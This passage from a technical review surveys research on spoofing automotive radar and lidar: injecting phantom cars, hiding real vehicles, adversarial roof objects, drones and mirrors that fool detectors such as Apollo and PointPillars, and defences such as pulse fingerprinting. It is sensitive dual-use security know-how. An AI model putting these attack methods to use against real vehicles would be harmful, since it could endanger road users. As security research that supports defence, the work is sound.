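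Komissarov and Wool (2021), in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, controlled the false distance and speed together. They objected that Sun and colleagues had faked motion only by changing the distance from one measurement to the next, which the radar's separate speed reading could expose. Sun and colleagues do, however, also describe how to fake speed through phase. In Komissarov and Wool's phantom emergency stop, the car ahead appeared to brake at 10 metres per second squared, and its distance fell from 60 metres to zero in about 3.5 seconds. In a second scenario, it appeared to speed away. They ran each scenario 15 times, and the average readings closely followed the intended curves.

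Their attacker had to know the radar's settings as well as its true distance and speed. The two devices worked far below the frequencies of car radar and exchanged their signals through cables. The cables also made the task easier because they carried no ordinary echo from the attacker's car. On a road, the radar would normally receive that echo along with the false signal, as in range gate pull-off.

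Ordean and Garcia (2022), in *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing*, spoofed a radar without cables at 77 gigahertz, in the band that current car radars use. Their attacker knew the main settings of the victim's sweep but did not synchronize with it. A typical radar of this kind transmits and listens for only about 1 percent of its cycle, so most unsynchronized signals would miss that window. The attacker sent sweeps more often than the victim did so that enough of them would fall within it. The timing varied from sweep to sweep, which made the false objects appear to move, though at well under 1 kilometre per hour. With two antennas, the attacker produced false objects at different angles.

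Ordean and Garcia also hid real objects by raising the noise around them. CFAR, the detection rule that compares each signal with its surroundings, then set its threshold too high to detect the real echoes. One version of CFAR missed every real object, while another still detected a metal reflector designed to return a strong echo.

These results come from two radars 4 metres apart. The victim radar's detection threshold was also unusually low, with a stated false-alarm probability of 0.39, compared with 0.0001 in the earlier CFAR example. A low threshold makes false objects easier to add but should make real ones harder to hide, so the removal is the more impressive result.

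In 2023 two groups spoofed radars without knowing their settings in advance. *mmSpoof*, by Vennam, Jain and colleagues, used a device that returns the radar's own signal at a shifted frequency. The copy keeps any code or pause built into the signal, just as a lidar relay preserves a pulse fingerprint. The device still has to measure the radar's signal first, because the shift needed to move an object by 10 metres depends on the chirp's slope. Any shift also changes the phase from chirp to chirp, which changes the reported speed. The team could control distance and speed separately because a tiny adjustment to the shift changes the speed while leaving the distance almost the same.

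Vennam and colleagues tested a commercial 24-gigahertz radar outdoors, including on a moving car, and changed its readings from up to 100 metres away. They also raised the signal strength as the false car came closer. In the moving tests, the median error was 1.8 percent for distance, or about half a metre at 30 metres, and 2.7 percent for speed. The paper subtracts these errors from 100 percent and calls the results "success rates" of 98 and 97 percent, but they measure accuracy, not how often the attack worked. An attacker can add 30 metres to the true distance without knowing it, but must know it to make the radar read exactly 10 metres.

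In *MadRadar*, Hunt, Angell and colleagues (2023) added, removed and moved detections. They call the attack black-box, meaning that the radar's configuration is unknown, not that of a network. After observing six measurements, the attacker estimates the radar's settings and predicts when the next measurement will start. An error of 20 nanoseconds in that prediction would misplace a false object by 3 metres. To remove an object, the attacker sends a sweep that nearly matches the radar's own, which creates clutter around the object and raises the CFAR threshold there. To move an object, the attacker removes the real one and adds a false one elsewhere.

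In simulations of radars in the car band, 90 percent of the false objects appeared within 1.09 metres and 0.12 metres per second of their target values. The physical prototype ran at only 1.5 gigahertz, with a radar that could barely separate objects 6 metres apart, and the corresponding errors were 9.67 metres and 1.80 metres per second. The prototype was still accurate enough to reverse a car's apparent motion in one test, where a car drove away at 9 metres per second and the victim's radar lost it and reported an approaching car instead.

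Real objects are harder to hide when they are close to the radar, because their echoes can be stronger than the attacker's signal. In simulations with the attacker 75 metres from the radar, the chance of detecting a real object fell steeply once the object was more than about 25 metres away. Military engineers use the term "burn-through range" for the distance at which the true echo overpowers the attacker's signal.

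Hunt and colleagues found that when the victim radar varied its start times at random, the attacker could no longer make false objects appear where it wanted them, but could still hide a real car with broader interference. The same imbalance occurs in lidar.

Neither of the 2023 groups could fake direction. In 2025, Xiao, Zhou and Yan addressed this in *Angular Exploitation of FMCW Radars in Autonomous Driving* with GhostRadar, which places false objects at chosen angles and distances. In a simulator that traces the paths of radar waves, the average errors were 0.45 metres in distance and 2.67 degrees in angle. That angular error shifts a false object sideways by less than a metre at a distance of 20 metres, but by 2.3 metres at 50 metres, which is more than half the width of a typical lane.

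An attacker can also create false returns without a transmitter. *A Survey on Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces Towards Practical Deployments* (2025) describes MetaWave, which uses unpowered tags to distort reflections of the radar's own signal. Across 20 environments, it manipulated range with 97 percent accuracy, angle with 96 percent and speed with 91 percent. But its designers have to model the scene and know the radar beforehand, and Hunt and colleagues note that such a tag cannot move its false object during the attack.

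### Where the experiments stopped

A false reading can affect driving only if it survives the later stages of processing, and most of the experiments ended before those stages.

| Experiment | Signal path | Direction of the false object | Last stage tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | by radio, 60 GHz | between two transmitters | driving software |
| Komissarov and Wool | through cables | not tested | distance and speed readings |
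| Ordean and Garcia | by radio, 77 GHz | several angles | detected distances and angle plots |
| Vennam and colleagues | by radio, 24 GHz | the attacker's own | distance and speed readings |
| Hunt and colleagues | simulated in the car band; by radio at 1.5 GHz | the attacker's own | point cloud grouped into objects |
| Xiao and colleagues | simulated | chosen by the attacker | simulated distance and angle |

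Komissarov and Wool write that their phantom stop would "probably" trigger emergency braking, but they did not connect a braking system. A production system might wait for several consistent detections or check them against a camera before braking. Only Sun and colleagues tested how false radar data affects driving software, and they distinguish their work from attacks on machine-learning models. Their test shows how Apollo plans around an obstacle that the radar has already reported, but not whether a neural network would mistake the false radar data for a car.

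Vennam and colleagues concede that a high-resolution imaging radar with advanced perception software could distinguish their false detections from a real vehicle. They expect the attack to degrade such a system's performance, but the attacker would not control what it reports.

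## When does a false lidar return become a false object?

Since 2019, lidar researchers have tested whether false returns make detectors report objects that aren't there, which most of the radar experiments did not test. The result depends on the detector, its training data and the number of false points.

### Sixty points against Apollo

Cao and colleagues wanted Apollo, Baidu's driving software, to report an obstacle about 5 metres in front of the car. They recorded false returns from a VLP-16 indoors, then digitally added them to point clouds that Baidu had collected on roads in Sunnyvale, California. Their first tests took no account of how the network works. They replayed false points from their own recordings and from the earlier attack by Shin and colleagues, tried their own points at 100 angles around the car, and generated 100 random patterns, each with 160 points between 4 and 6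 metres away. Apollo reported no obstacle in any of these tests.

The false points were probably too few and too close together. A real car just ahead produces about 2,000 points across 15 degrees, while Cao and colleagues could reliably inject about 60 across 8 degrees. But Apollo identifies obstacles from the network's scores, so an attacker who knows how those scores depend on the points can search for a small pattern that scores high enough to be detected as an obstacle.

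Cao and colleagues made that search with full knowledge of the network. They could rotate the recorded points around the lidar, shift them in distance and stretch their height to raise objectness and positiveness, the two values that Apollo compares with its thresholds. A standard search produced a false obstacle in about 30 percent of cases. It often got stuck because small changes to the points made the scores jump erratically, while large changes hardly affected them. Starting the search from many different positions raised the success rate to about 75 percent.

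The success rate depends heavily on the number of points in the attack. Across 300 scans and attacks with 20, 40 and 60 points, the better search raised average success from 18.9 to 43.3 percent. Only the 60-point attack reached the headline figure of 75 percent.

The patterns still worked when conditions changed slightly. A 60-point pattern designed for one scan worked, on average, more than 75 percent of the time over the next 15 scans, or about a second and a half of driving. When the team applied the same changes to new recordings of false points, which differed slightly from the first, 90 percent succeeded. Apollo classified every successful fake as a vehicle, although the team had not targeted any particular class.

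One false car contained 283 points, of which the attacker had injected only 20. The rest were true returns from the road surface. Apollo's flat grid keeps so little height information that it can fail to distinguish a low object from the ground around it. The injected points raised the scores, and the software then grouped the surrounding road points with them.

The experiment covered one detector, false points from one lidar and 30 seconds of recorded driving. The team never aimed the attack at a car on the road. White-box access is also a strong assumption, although Cao and colleagues argue that an attacker could get it by reverse engineering the software.

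*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, the 2020 paper that raised the number of injected points to 200, shows that these patterns were specific to the network they targeted. The researchers used Cao and colleagues' method to make 20 patterns that deceived a later version of the network, Apollo 5.0, but none of them deceived PointPillars or PointRCNN. The paper also weakens the earlier result that untailored points fail, because such points succeeded far more often when replayed against Apollo 5.0 than against the other two detectors. The researchers suspect that the flat grid is again the cause, because it discards so much of the original point cloud.

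### Cars with most of their points missing

It was still unclear why a detector would accept 60 points as a car that should have 2,000. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* starts from the fact that a real car can produce very few points when another vehicle hides most of it or when it is far away. A detector has to recognise cars in both cases, or it would miss much of the traffic.

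The number of points on a car falls roughly with the square of its distance. A car that produces 2,000 points at 6 metres should produce about

2,000 × (6 / 30)² = 80 points

at 30 metres. Now suppose somebody moves those 80 points to 6 metres without adding any. About 1,920 laser beams that should have hit the car now pass straight through it and return from whatever is behind. A solid car cannot do that. Similarly, a car can be half hidden only if something stands in front of it.

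The researchers tested whether detectors apply these rules. They used KITTI, a public collection of driving scenes often used to test detectors. They picked 100 partly hidden cars and 100 cars more than 30 metres away, then moved only the points of each car to a clear spot 5 to 8 metres ahead. Apollo 5.0, PointPillars and PointRCNN still detected every car. Their confidence shifted by less than 10 percent for 99.5 percent of the hidden cars, and by less than 7.5 percent for 99.5 percent of the distant cars.

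The design of the networks partly explains this. They process small neighbourhoods of points, and the vehicle that hides a car may stand several metres in front of it. The network can therefore learn to complete a half-visible car without learning that something must be hiding the other half. Detectors also treat cars much the same wherever they stand. PointRCNN, for example, measures each candidate object's points from the object's centre. This helps it recognise cars at different distances, but it also discards the information needed to tell that the sparse car is impossible.

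An attacker using this method needs no access to the network. The team collected 100 sparse cars from KITTI and made another 100 by simulating a lidar scan of a 3D car model. They added these to about 15,000 KITTI point clouds, 5 to 8 metres ahead of the lidar, and counted a success when the detector reported a vehicle there with confidence above its usual threshold. With more than 60 points, the attack succeeded over 80 percent of the time against all three detectors. The success rate levelled off at around 85 percent above 80 points. One pattern of 38 points, less than 5 degrees wide, caused all three to report a vehicle.

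Almost all of these tests were digital. The team produced only two of the designed patterns with a real laser and lidar, one of 140 points and one of 47. When the team added these recorded patterns to the KITTI scans, the attack succeeded in 98 percent of cases against PointPillars, 88 percent against Apollo and 75 percent against PointRCNN. Laboratory recordings include the sensor's real errors, so these results are better evidence than results from simulated patterns, but two patterns are a small sample. In a separate simulation, position errors of around 10 centimetres lowered the success rate only to about 70 percent.

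These fakes are unconvincing in the sense used earlier. The attacker creates a measurement error, but the point cloud still contains evidence that the car isn't there, and the network doesn't use it. Two defences in the same paper, CARLO and SVF, use that evidence to cut the attack's mean success rate to 5.5 and 2.3 percent, respectively.

Training the detector on examples of the attack worked much less well. When the researchers retrained PointPillars and PointRCNN with two 60-point fakes added to each training scan, the attack's success rate fell only from 83.6 to 70.1 percent on PointPillars and from 88.3 to 79.7 percent on PointRCNN. Performance on KITTI's hardest real cars, which include the heavily hidden ones, dropped by more than 10 percent, because retraining had made the detectors slightly more likely to reject any car with few lidar points, including real ones.

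The team also attacked PointPillars and PointRCNN at several stages of their training. As the detectors got better at finding real cars, they also mistook false cars for real ones more often. Progress on KITTI includes learning to recognise cars from fewer points, which helps explain this result.

### Enough points for a whole car

All these attacks used sparse patterns because the equipment could not produce dense ones. Sato and colleagues removed that limit by injecting whole-car patterns into the VLP-16, so attackers no longer needed to exploit a weakness in the network. The 2020 paper had already estimated that once an attacker could inject about 1,500 points, the detector would arguably have no way to tell the fake from a real car, and that braking would then be the safer response.

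Sato and colleagues simulated this kind of fake car at distances from 0 to 14 metres in 15 versions of a KITTI scene, and tested five detectors trained on KITTI. When the lidar did not randomize its timing, PointPillars and SECOND reported the false car in every case, PV-RCNN in 97 percent, 3DSSD in 93 percent and Part-A2 in 80 percent. The fake worked on detectors with considerably different designs, as one would expect if it was convincing. PointPillars, SECOND and Part-A2 sort the points into columns or small boxes, 3DSSD works on the points directly, and PV-RCNN combines the two approaches.

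The evidence for the complete chain is weaker than those percentages suggest. The team showed it could control the injected shape on a lidar with 16 lasers, but KITTI's scans come from one with 64. Nobody in these studies injected a complete car of chosen shape into a 64-laser lidar and then ran a detector on the output. The success criterion was also lenient, since any overlap between the reported box and the intended car counted.

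### The effect of assumed errors

A simulated attack needs a realistic model of how far the false points land from their intended places. Earlier studies had guessed. Sato and colleagues measured the errors on the VLP-16 and used this model:

false position = intended position + (e_random + e_point + e_scan) × u

As before, u is the direction of the laser beam. The first error comes from the lidar's timing randomization and is zero for the VLP-16. The other two have standard deviations of 10 centimetres for each point and 35 centimetres for the scan as a whole.

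An error of 35 centimetres shifts the whole fake car nearer or farther but leaves its shape almost intact, so a detector is unlikely to reject the car because of it. Errors of 10 centimetres from point to point roughen the car's surface, but the bumps are much smaller than the car.

The model Hallyburton and colleagues used in 2022 instead moved the false points an average of one metre forward and one metre up, with further random errors in all three directions, although outside light cannot lift a point off its beam. These exaggerated errors generally made the simulated attacks less successful than the measured errors did. A detector that seemed to resist an attack in the older simulation might therefore have been rejecting a badly distorted car that no real attack on that lidar would produce.

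### One design, five training sets

Timing randomization introduces a much larger error, which also differs from point to point. Sato and colleagues simulated the randomization of five real lidars and tested its effect on five versions of the PointPillars detector, which shared a basic design but had different training data. Four were each trained on a different public driving dataset (KITTI, Waymo, Lyft or nuScenes). The fifth came from Apollo, whose training data are private. The table shows how often each version reported the false car.

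| Simulated lidar | Typical distance error | KITTI | Waymo | Apollo | Lyft | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | no randomization | 100% | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Helios | 1.5 m | 2% | 26% | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| L515 | 7.5 m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Horizon | 26 m | 39% | 7% | 0% | 96% | 100% |
| OS1-32 | 33 m | 47% | 12% | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| Pixell | 110 m | 60% | 36% | 1% | 96% | 100% |

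The Helios lidar's randomization turns the flat back of a false car into a cloud several metres deep. How often PointPillars detected this cloud as a car depended on its training data: 2 percent of cases with KITTI, 26 percent with Waymo, 48 percent with Apollo, and 100 percent with Lyft or nuScenes, where the randomization gave no protection.

The measurement error was statistically the same in all five cases, so the difference arose in the detector. Because the results depend on the detector as well as the lidar, a test on KITTI alone would suggest that the Helios almost completely prevents false cars, while a test on nuScenes alone would suggest that it does nothing to prevent them.

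Training data mattered more than architecture in these tests. Averaged over the five randomized lidars, the five designs trained on KITTI accepted between 16 percent (3DSSD) and 34 percent (SECOND) of the false cars. The five versions of PointPillars accepted between 10 percent, when trained on Apollo's data, and 100 percent, when trained on nuScenes.

In the table, success for most versions is lowest at the L515's error of 7.5 metres and rises again as the errors grow. Sato and colleagues recommend as much randomization as possible, but in these figures more randomization does not steadily reduce success. This may be because very large errors thin the false car out instead of smearing it. If errors spread evenly over 45 metres in either direction, as on the Horizon, only about 5 percent of the points land within the 4.5-metre length of a car. A fake that starts with 2,000 points then leaves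 about 100 near the intended place, which may look like a car that is mostly hidden. The lenient success criterion may also contribute, because a stray detection counts if it only touches the intended position.

### Ten points and the cost of recognising them

The Lyft and nuScenes versions accept almost anything because they need very few points to detect a car. Sato and colleagues removed points from the false car at random and found that both versions still detected it every time with only 10 points left. This is useful on the road, where a parked van may hide all but a corner of the next car, but it also means that an attacker needs to place only a few points correctly.

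The same sensitivity helps against removal attacks. If an attack erases most of a real car's points, a detector that needs 10 may still find the car, while one that needs 100 will miss it. In the tests, the versions trained on Waymo's and Apollo's data were much better at rejecting false cars than the Lyft and nuScenes versions, but much worse at detecting real cars during a removal attack. Sato and colleagues suggest that the training sets strike different balances between false alarms and missed cars.

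Any detector must trade false detections against missed ones, and an attacker can choose which error to exploit. Suppose a detector reports a car whenever it finds at least k suitable points. An attacker who wants to add a car must inject k points, while one who wants to hide a car with N points must disturb more than N − k of them. Lowering k makes adding a car easier and hiding one harder. Real detectors also consider how the points are arranged, but this simplified example shows why changing the threshold alone cannot make both attacks harder.

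Pulse fingerprinting protects much better against removal than against injection. Sato and colleagues simulated the Hesai XT32's version, which lets through only about 100 false points. It lowered the success of injection by 3 percent on average, because 100 well-placed points are enough to form a sparse car. It lowered the success of removal by 63 percent compared with the unprotected VLP-16, because a nearby car with 2,000 points that loses 100 still has 95 percent of them.

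The injection figure is based on the assumption that a random selection of the points in the attacker's chosen shape survives. On the real XT32, the team had injected random points, not a thinned-out car. Adding timing randomization to the same fingerprinting made little difference to injection. The simulated fingerprinting prevented many false cars only when it let through as few as 10 points, and even then the Lyft and nuScenes versions detected them.

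The remaining risk of removal again depended on the detector. Despite the simulated fingerprinting, removal worked in up to 32 percent of cases against PointPillars with Apollo's training data, the version that had accepted the fewest false cars under timing randomization. The 63 percent average also describes an attack that was not adapted to fingerprinting, whereas the later attack on moving cars was.

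Timing randomization was less useful against removal than against injection. Removal succeeded 35 percent less often on average with the Helios than with the VLP-16, perhaps because some scattered points happened to stay close enough for the detector to find the car.

Sato and colleagues also tried removal on real vehicles. They directed rapid, unsynchronized pulses at a stationary lidar that was scanning five cars, and ran Apollo's version of PointPillars on the output. The detector missed all five cars in 100 consecutive scans, or more than 10 seconds. The attack had left only scattered points in place of the cars' shapes. A better detector may not help much when the data contain so little evidence of a car.

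An attack can hide a real object without removing all of its lidar points. Sato and colleagues describe a 2021 attack by Hau and colleagues that placed only about 200 false points inside the box around a real car, where a lidar normally measures nothing because its returns come from the car's surface. The changed pattern could make the detector miss the car even though many of its true points remained. Like the sparse false car, this attack depends on a weakness in the network.

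### Newer detectors

Most attack research still uses detectors from the generation of PointPillars (2019) and SECOND (2018). *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including much newer ones. Some process one scan at a time, others combine up to 32 successive scans, and one also uses camera images.

ATLAS adds simulated attacks to 195 driving sequences from Waymo's public data, each about 20 seconds long, and contains more than 460,000 point clouds. The injection tests copy 100 to 1,000 points from real vehicles in other scenes and place them 15 to 20 metres ahead. In some sequences the false car keeps a fixed distance from the lidar, as it might if the attacker drove alongside. In others it stays at one place on the road while the car approaches. The simulation also removes real points that the false car would hide, which makes the occlusion more realistic than adding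 a few points to an otherwise unchanged scan.

The removal tests erase 90 to 100 percent of the points in a sector between 10 and 60 degrees wide, centred on a real vehicle. They also account for the chance that the attack fails to start in a given scan, using probabilities from physical tests. Both kinds of attack last 32 scans, or about 3.2 seconds, and alternate with equally long periods without interference. When an attack begins, a detector that combines several scans therefore has clean data in memory, which false data gradually replace.

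The detectors that performed better on ordinary driving data tended to resist removal better, but they accepted more false cars. Zhang and colleagues ranked the nine models by their resistance to each attack and found that models ranked high on one usually ranked low on the other. One ranking accounted for 87 percent of the variation in the other (R² = 0.87). Sato and colleagues had found the same trade-off between training sets, and the 2020 experiments had found that detectors accepted more false cars as their training progressed. ATLAS extends the pattern to a range of modern designs.

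Zhang and colleagues trace the weakness to a common training technique called object database sampling, which copies labelled cars from some scans and pastes them into others so that the network has more examples to learn from. The ATLAS injection attack does nearly the same thing. Training on thousands of pasted cars does little to teach a detector to reject them. This is encouraging in one respect, because developers can change a training method more easily than they can change the lidars in cars already on the road.

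However, the network is not always wrong to accept these fakes. By the earlier rule of thumb, a car with 2,000 points at 6.5 metres would have fewer than 300 at 17.5 metres. The stronger injection attacks in ATLAS use 300 to 1,000 points copied from real vehicles, so they may be close to convincing. A detector that accepts them may simply be good at recognising cars. The comparison is better evidence about the network when the fake is sparse or contradicts the rest of the scene.

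The way ATLAS measures success may also strengthen the correlation. It compares the reported box with the true one by intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = volume shared by both boxes / total volume covered by the two boxes

An IoU of 1 means a perfect match, and ATLAS requires at least 0.7. If two identical boxes, each 4.5 metres long, are offset lengthwise by one metre, their IoU is only 3.5 / 5.5, or 0.64. A detector that reports a car one metre out of place therefore counts as having resisted the attack in an injection test, where the car is false, and as having missed the car in a removal test, where it is real. A more precise detector would look more vulnerable to injection and less vulnerable to removal even if it reported the same cars. Sato and colleagues counted any overlap as a match, so the success rates of the two studies are not directly comparable.

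ATLAS modelled its injection on PLA-LiDAR, the 2023 attack that replays recorded vehicles through a real lidar. Zhang and colleagues report that PLA-LiDAR could inject up to 4,200 points, but its success rate in producing false detections ranged from 51 to 98 percent against two older detectors, PointPillars and SECOND.

### Which parts of a car the detector needs

The number of points is only part of the explanation, because some points affect the detector more than others. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) examines which parts of a car the detectors PointPillars and SECOND rely on. It uses integrated gradients, which moves the lidar points in small steps from starting positions to their true positions and adds up how strongly each point affects the output along the way. The paper combines the results from thousands of KITTI and nuScenes scenes into a single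 map of a typical car seen from above.

The areas that most influenced detection were along the car's edges. PointPillars relied most on the left corner, and SECOND on an L-shaped strip along two sides. Points near the middle mattered less, and some slightly reduced the detector's confidence. This makes sense because lidar measures surfaces, and a corner shows where a car ends and which way it faces, while a flat patch from the middle could belong to many other objects.

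You and colleagues then used the map to hide cars in simulation. They divided the view into frustums, one-degree-wide wedges with their tips at the lidar, and changed the points in the most influential wedges first. With a limit of 20 wedges, they hid 96.55 percent of nearby cars in nuScenes, while their simulated versions of two earlier removal attacks hid 78.29 and 73.47 percent. With the map, changing 10 wedges on nuScenes or 15 on KITTI was enough to match what the earlier attacks achieved with 20.

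Hiding smaller or more distant objects took even fewer wedges. Three wedges hid 97 percent of pedestrians in KITTI, compared with about 74 percent for the earlier attacks, and five hid 94.5 percent of cars around 25 metres away. Whether the simulation erased the points or shifted them along their beams made little difference, while the choice of wedges had much more effect.

The comparison somewhat favours the new method because You and colleagues aimed the earlier attacks at the centre of each object, and their own map shows that the centre of a car matters least. Part of the gain may come from avoiding a poor target rather than from knowing exactly which wedges to choose. The map also guided a more efficient version of Hau and colleagues' attack, which changes individual points. With 1,200 points, this version hid 91 percent of cars in KITTI, over 37 percentage points more than the original.

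The researchers describe an attacker who can see a detector's outputs but not its inner workings. Making the map requires the gradients of some detector, but not necessarily the one under attack. A map made from PointPillars hid 94.84 percent of cars from SECOND, while SECOND's own map hid 88.12 percent. A map made from KITTI data worked on nuScenes at least as well as one made from nuScenes itself. Cao and colleagues' optimized patterns, which exploited the details of one network, had failed on other detectors. The car's edges, by contrast, seem to matter to both PointPillars and SECOND.

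You and colleagues also simulated aiming errors, moving the chosen wedges by up to 4 degrees to match the errors implied by Sato and colleagues' measurements. The attack still hid at least 94 percent of nearby cars. The researchers then applied the lower removal rates that earlier physical tests had found at higher speeds. At 50 kilometres per hour, using the map raised the attack's success rate for pedestrians from 67.38 to 92.70 percent. But nobody has yet used the map with a real laser and lidar, and the study covers only two older detectors. In ATLAS, the stronger modern detectors were better at finding real cars after removal attacks, so they may rely less on a few corners.

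## Can a network err when the lidar measures correctly?

The attacks on detectors described so far began with false or missing lidar points, but a network can also draw the wrong conclusion when every point is correct. For example, a detector may miss a car with an unusual load on its roof even when the lidar measures both the car and the load correctly.

Errors that a network makes on correct lidar measurements are the clearest evidence about networks, because nothing else has failed. If a car is missing from the list of detected objects although all its points are in the point cloud, the network has failed to use information it had. One way to check the measurement is to run a second detector on the same point cloud. If the second detector finds the car, the measurement was good enough.

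Pulse fingerprinting and timing randomization cannot help against a roof load, because the returning light is the lidar's own and bounced off a solid object at the reported distance. An authenticity check would correctly accept every point.

### A printed object on the road

*Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) introduced LiDAR-Adv, an algorithm that searches for shapes that a detector misjudges. The researchers 3D-printed one of these shapes, scanned it with a lidar on a moving car and ran Baidu Apollo's lidar software on the scans. Apollo missed the object in all 36 scans but detected an ordinary box in 12 of 18. It classified another generated shape as a pedestrian.

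This test was physical, unlike most later ones, but it was small. Apollo missed even the box in a third of the scans, so it was already not very reliable at detecting objects of this kind. The test also included no other detector, and a shape that exploits Apollo's flat grid may not work on a network that keeps more of the data.

### A load that hides the car beneath it

Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, placed the object on a car's roof and tested whether the detector would miss the whole car. They did this only in simulation, calculating where KITTI's lidar beams would hit the object and adding those points to real scans. A single object had to work on many cars and scenes. A search that used only the detector's outputs did about as well as one that used its gradients.

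The table shows the percentage of previously detected cars that each object hid. PIXOR is a detector that views the scene from above.

| Object made against | Tested on PIXOR | Tested on PointRCNN | Tested on PointPillars |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIXOR | 77.3% | 20.1% | 8.2% |
| PointRCNN | 33.3% | 32.3% | 20.5% |
| PointPillars | 54.9% | 28.4% | 57.5% |

The paper's headline figure of 80 percent therefore applies only to PIXOR. An object made to fool PIXOR was almost useless against PointPillars, although one made to fool PointPillars worked fairly well against PIXOR. Tu and colleagues also trained two copies of PIXOR that differed only in their random starting values. An object made to fool the first copy hid 54 percent of cars from the second, and one made to fool the second hid 74 percent from the first.

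PointRCNN resisted the attack best, probably because it proposes a candidate box from every point. A nearby car has many points, so the object would have to suppress many proposals at once. The attack almost never worked close to the lidar and worked better as the distance grew. This is better for a driving system than the reverse, since the nearest cars leave the least time to brake.

As in ATLAS, a match required an IoU of at least 0.7, so a car could count as hidden when its box was only slightly out of place. The team also plotted detection across a range of thresholds and found a large drop, which suggests that misplaced boxes are not the whole explanation.

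The most worrying result is that objects no attacker has altered can hide a car when carried on its roof. A couch hid the car in 23 percent of cases, a canoe in 27 percent and a chair in 14 percent. Moving the couch's surface by at most 3 centimetres raised its rate to 69 percent, and a separate network still recognised it as a couch.

Tu and colleagues point out that roof loads are rare in the training data. When they retrained PIXOR on cars with random shapes on their roofs, a newly made object hid only 14 percent of cars, and ordinary accuracy did not fall. Much of the failure therefore came from a gap in the training data. Retraining had helped far less against sparse false cars, perhaps because those look like real cars that are partly hidden. A car with a couch on top still has the shape of a car, so a network can learn to accept it with little loss of accuracy.

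### Positions instead of shapes

An attack that uses a specially shaped object works only if the object keeps its shape and its place. In *Can We Use Arbitrary Objects to Attack LiDAR Perception in Autonomous Driving?* (2021), Zhu, Miao and colleagues removed the need for a special shape. They found that almost any object that reflects laser light can hide a car from a detector when placed at a few critical positions around the car. Most of these positions were near the car's edges, where You and colleagues later found the most influential points for other detectors.

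On 200 KITTI scans, the method hid the car from PIXOR in up to 93 percent of cases. More than half of the successes needed a four-point cluster at only one or two positions. Shifting the clusters by up to 40 centimetres made almost no difference. When Zhu and colleagues moved Tu's rooftop object by 15 centimetres, its success rate fell from 77 to 43 percent.

In a physical test, two drones hovered near a target car while a second car carrying a lidar approached it from 30 metres to 5. Each drone added only three to five points to the scan. PIXOR missed the target car in 88.5 percent of 801 scans. The miss rate was close to 100 percent beyond 20 metres and about 80 percent within 10, where the lidar collected more points from the target car. The approaching car moved at only about 2 metres per second.

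Zhu and colleagues calculated new object positions for each of three other detectors, and the method also succeeded against these, in 71 to 89 percent of cases. This shows that several networks share the weakness, but not whether one arrangement of objects would deceive them all. The researchers also concede that positions found on one street may not work on another.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

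The rooftop attack looked weaker when Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated it on five detectors with its original settings, in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*. They measured average precision, a score that combines how many cars a detector finds with how many of its reports are correct. When detections were scored from above, as in the original study, the object caused a relative fall in average precision of 2 to 16 percent. These figures are not directly comparable with Tu's, which count the cars that disappeared.

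The comparison with a plain sphere is more informative because it uses the same measure for both objects. Tu and colleagues had reported that the undeformed sphere their search started from had little effect on PIXOR. In the new tests, the sphere did anywhere from a tenth as much harm as the designed object to almost three times as much, depending on the detector. The sphere lowered PV-RCNN's score by 6.5 percent, while the designed object lowered it by only 2.3 percent.

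Cheng and colleagues improved the method and did more damage to all five detectors. But when they moved the objects from KITTI to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, the plain sphere did about as much harm as the best designed objects on three of the five. For those three, having something unusual on the roof apparently mattered more than its exact shape.

Transfer between detectors was again uneven. Objects made against PointPillars transferred best, as in 2020, while those made against Voxel R-CNN did little better than the sphere against other detectors. The team also printed one object and demonstrated the attack with a real lidar and a small car, but did not measure how often it works.

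These five detectors date from 2018 to 2021. In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) compared two newer ones, PillarNeSt and FocalFormer3D, with the older PointPillars and CenterPoint. They changed the point clouds directly, and all but one of their attacks used full knowledge of the network. On nuScenes, moving points lowered the average precision for cars by 66 percent on CenterPoint, 39 percent on FocalFormer3D, 20 percent on PillarNeSt and 10 percent on PointPillars. Adding points reversed the order, with PointPillars losing 85 percent and PillarNeSt 32 percent, while the other two lost less than 8 percent each.

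A detector's vulnerability depends more on how it groups lidar points than on its age. PillarNeSt groups them into columns, as PointPillars does, while CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D use small boxes. Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that recent models are as vulnerable as their predecessors. However, the one black-box attack they tested typically lowered performance by less than 2.6 percent, so an attacker without access to the network might achieve much less than one with it. That attack also tightly limits its changes, so its small effect is little evidence of what a bulky object on a roof could do.

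Adding points to a file resembles placing an object, but a file can contain points that no solid surface would produce. The study is therefore good evidence that newer networks can still misjudge slightly altered data, but only indirect evidence about real objects. Neither study tested a physical object on FocalFormer3D or PillarNeSt. The early finding that networks can misread correct measurements has held up, but the idea that one object could hide cars from most detectors has not.

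### Mirrors

A mirror needs no special shape and deceives the lidar in another way. The lidar's pulse hits the mirror, bounces to a real object and returns by the same route. The lidar times this trip correctly but assumes that the light travelled in a straight line, so it places the point behind the mirror:

reported range = distance from lidar to mirror + distance from mirror to object

If the mirror is 5 metres away and the object is 4 metres from the mirror, the light travels 18 metres in all. The lidar therefore records a point 9 metres away along the original beam, where there may be nothing.

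Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, tested this with flat mirrors and a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, with CenterPoint as its detector. The smallest mirror surface produced a phantom object that the software labelled "unknown". With larger surfaces, the software labelled it a car, first with 65 percent confidence and then with 74 percent. In one arrangement, the mirror reflected the test car, which stopped for its own image. The car was moving at 8 kilometres per hour in dry weather.

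Checking that the light is authentic also fails to protect against mirrors. Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) note in *MirrorGuard* that every phantom point comes from a genuine timing of the lidar's own pulse, so a fingerprint cannot expose it. The error is still in the measurement, rather than in the network's reading of it, because the lidar reports points where there is only air. This happens even though the timing is correct and no attacker has sent a signal.

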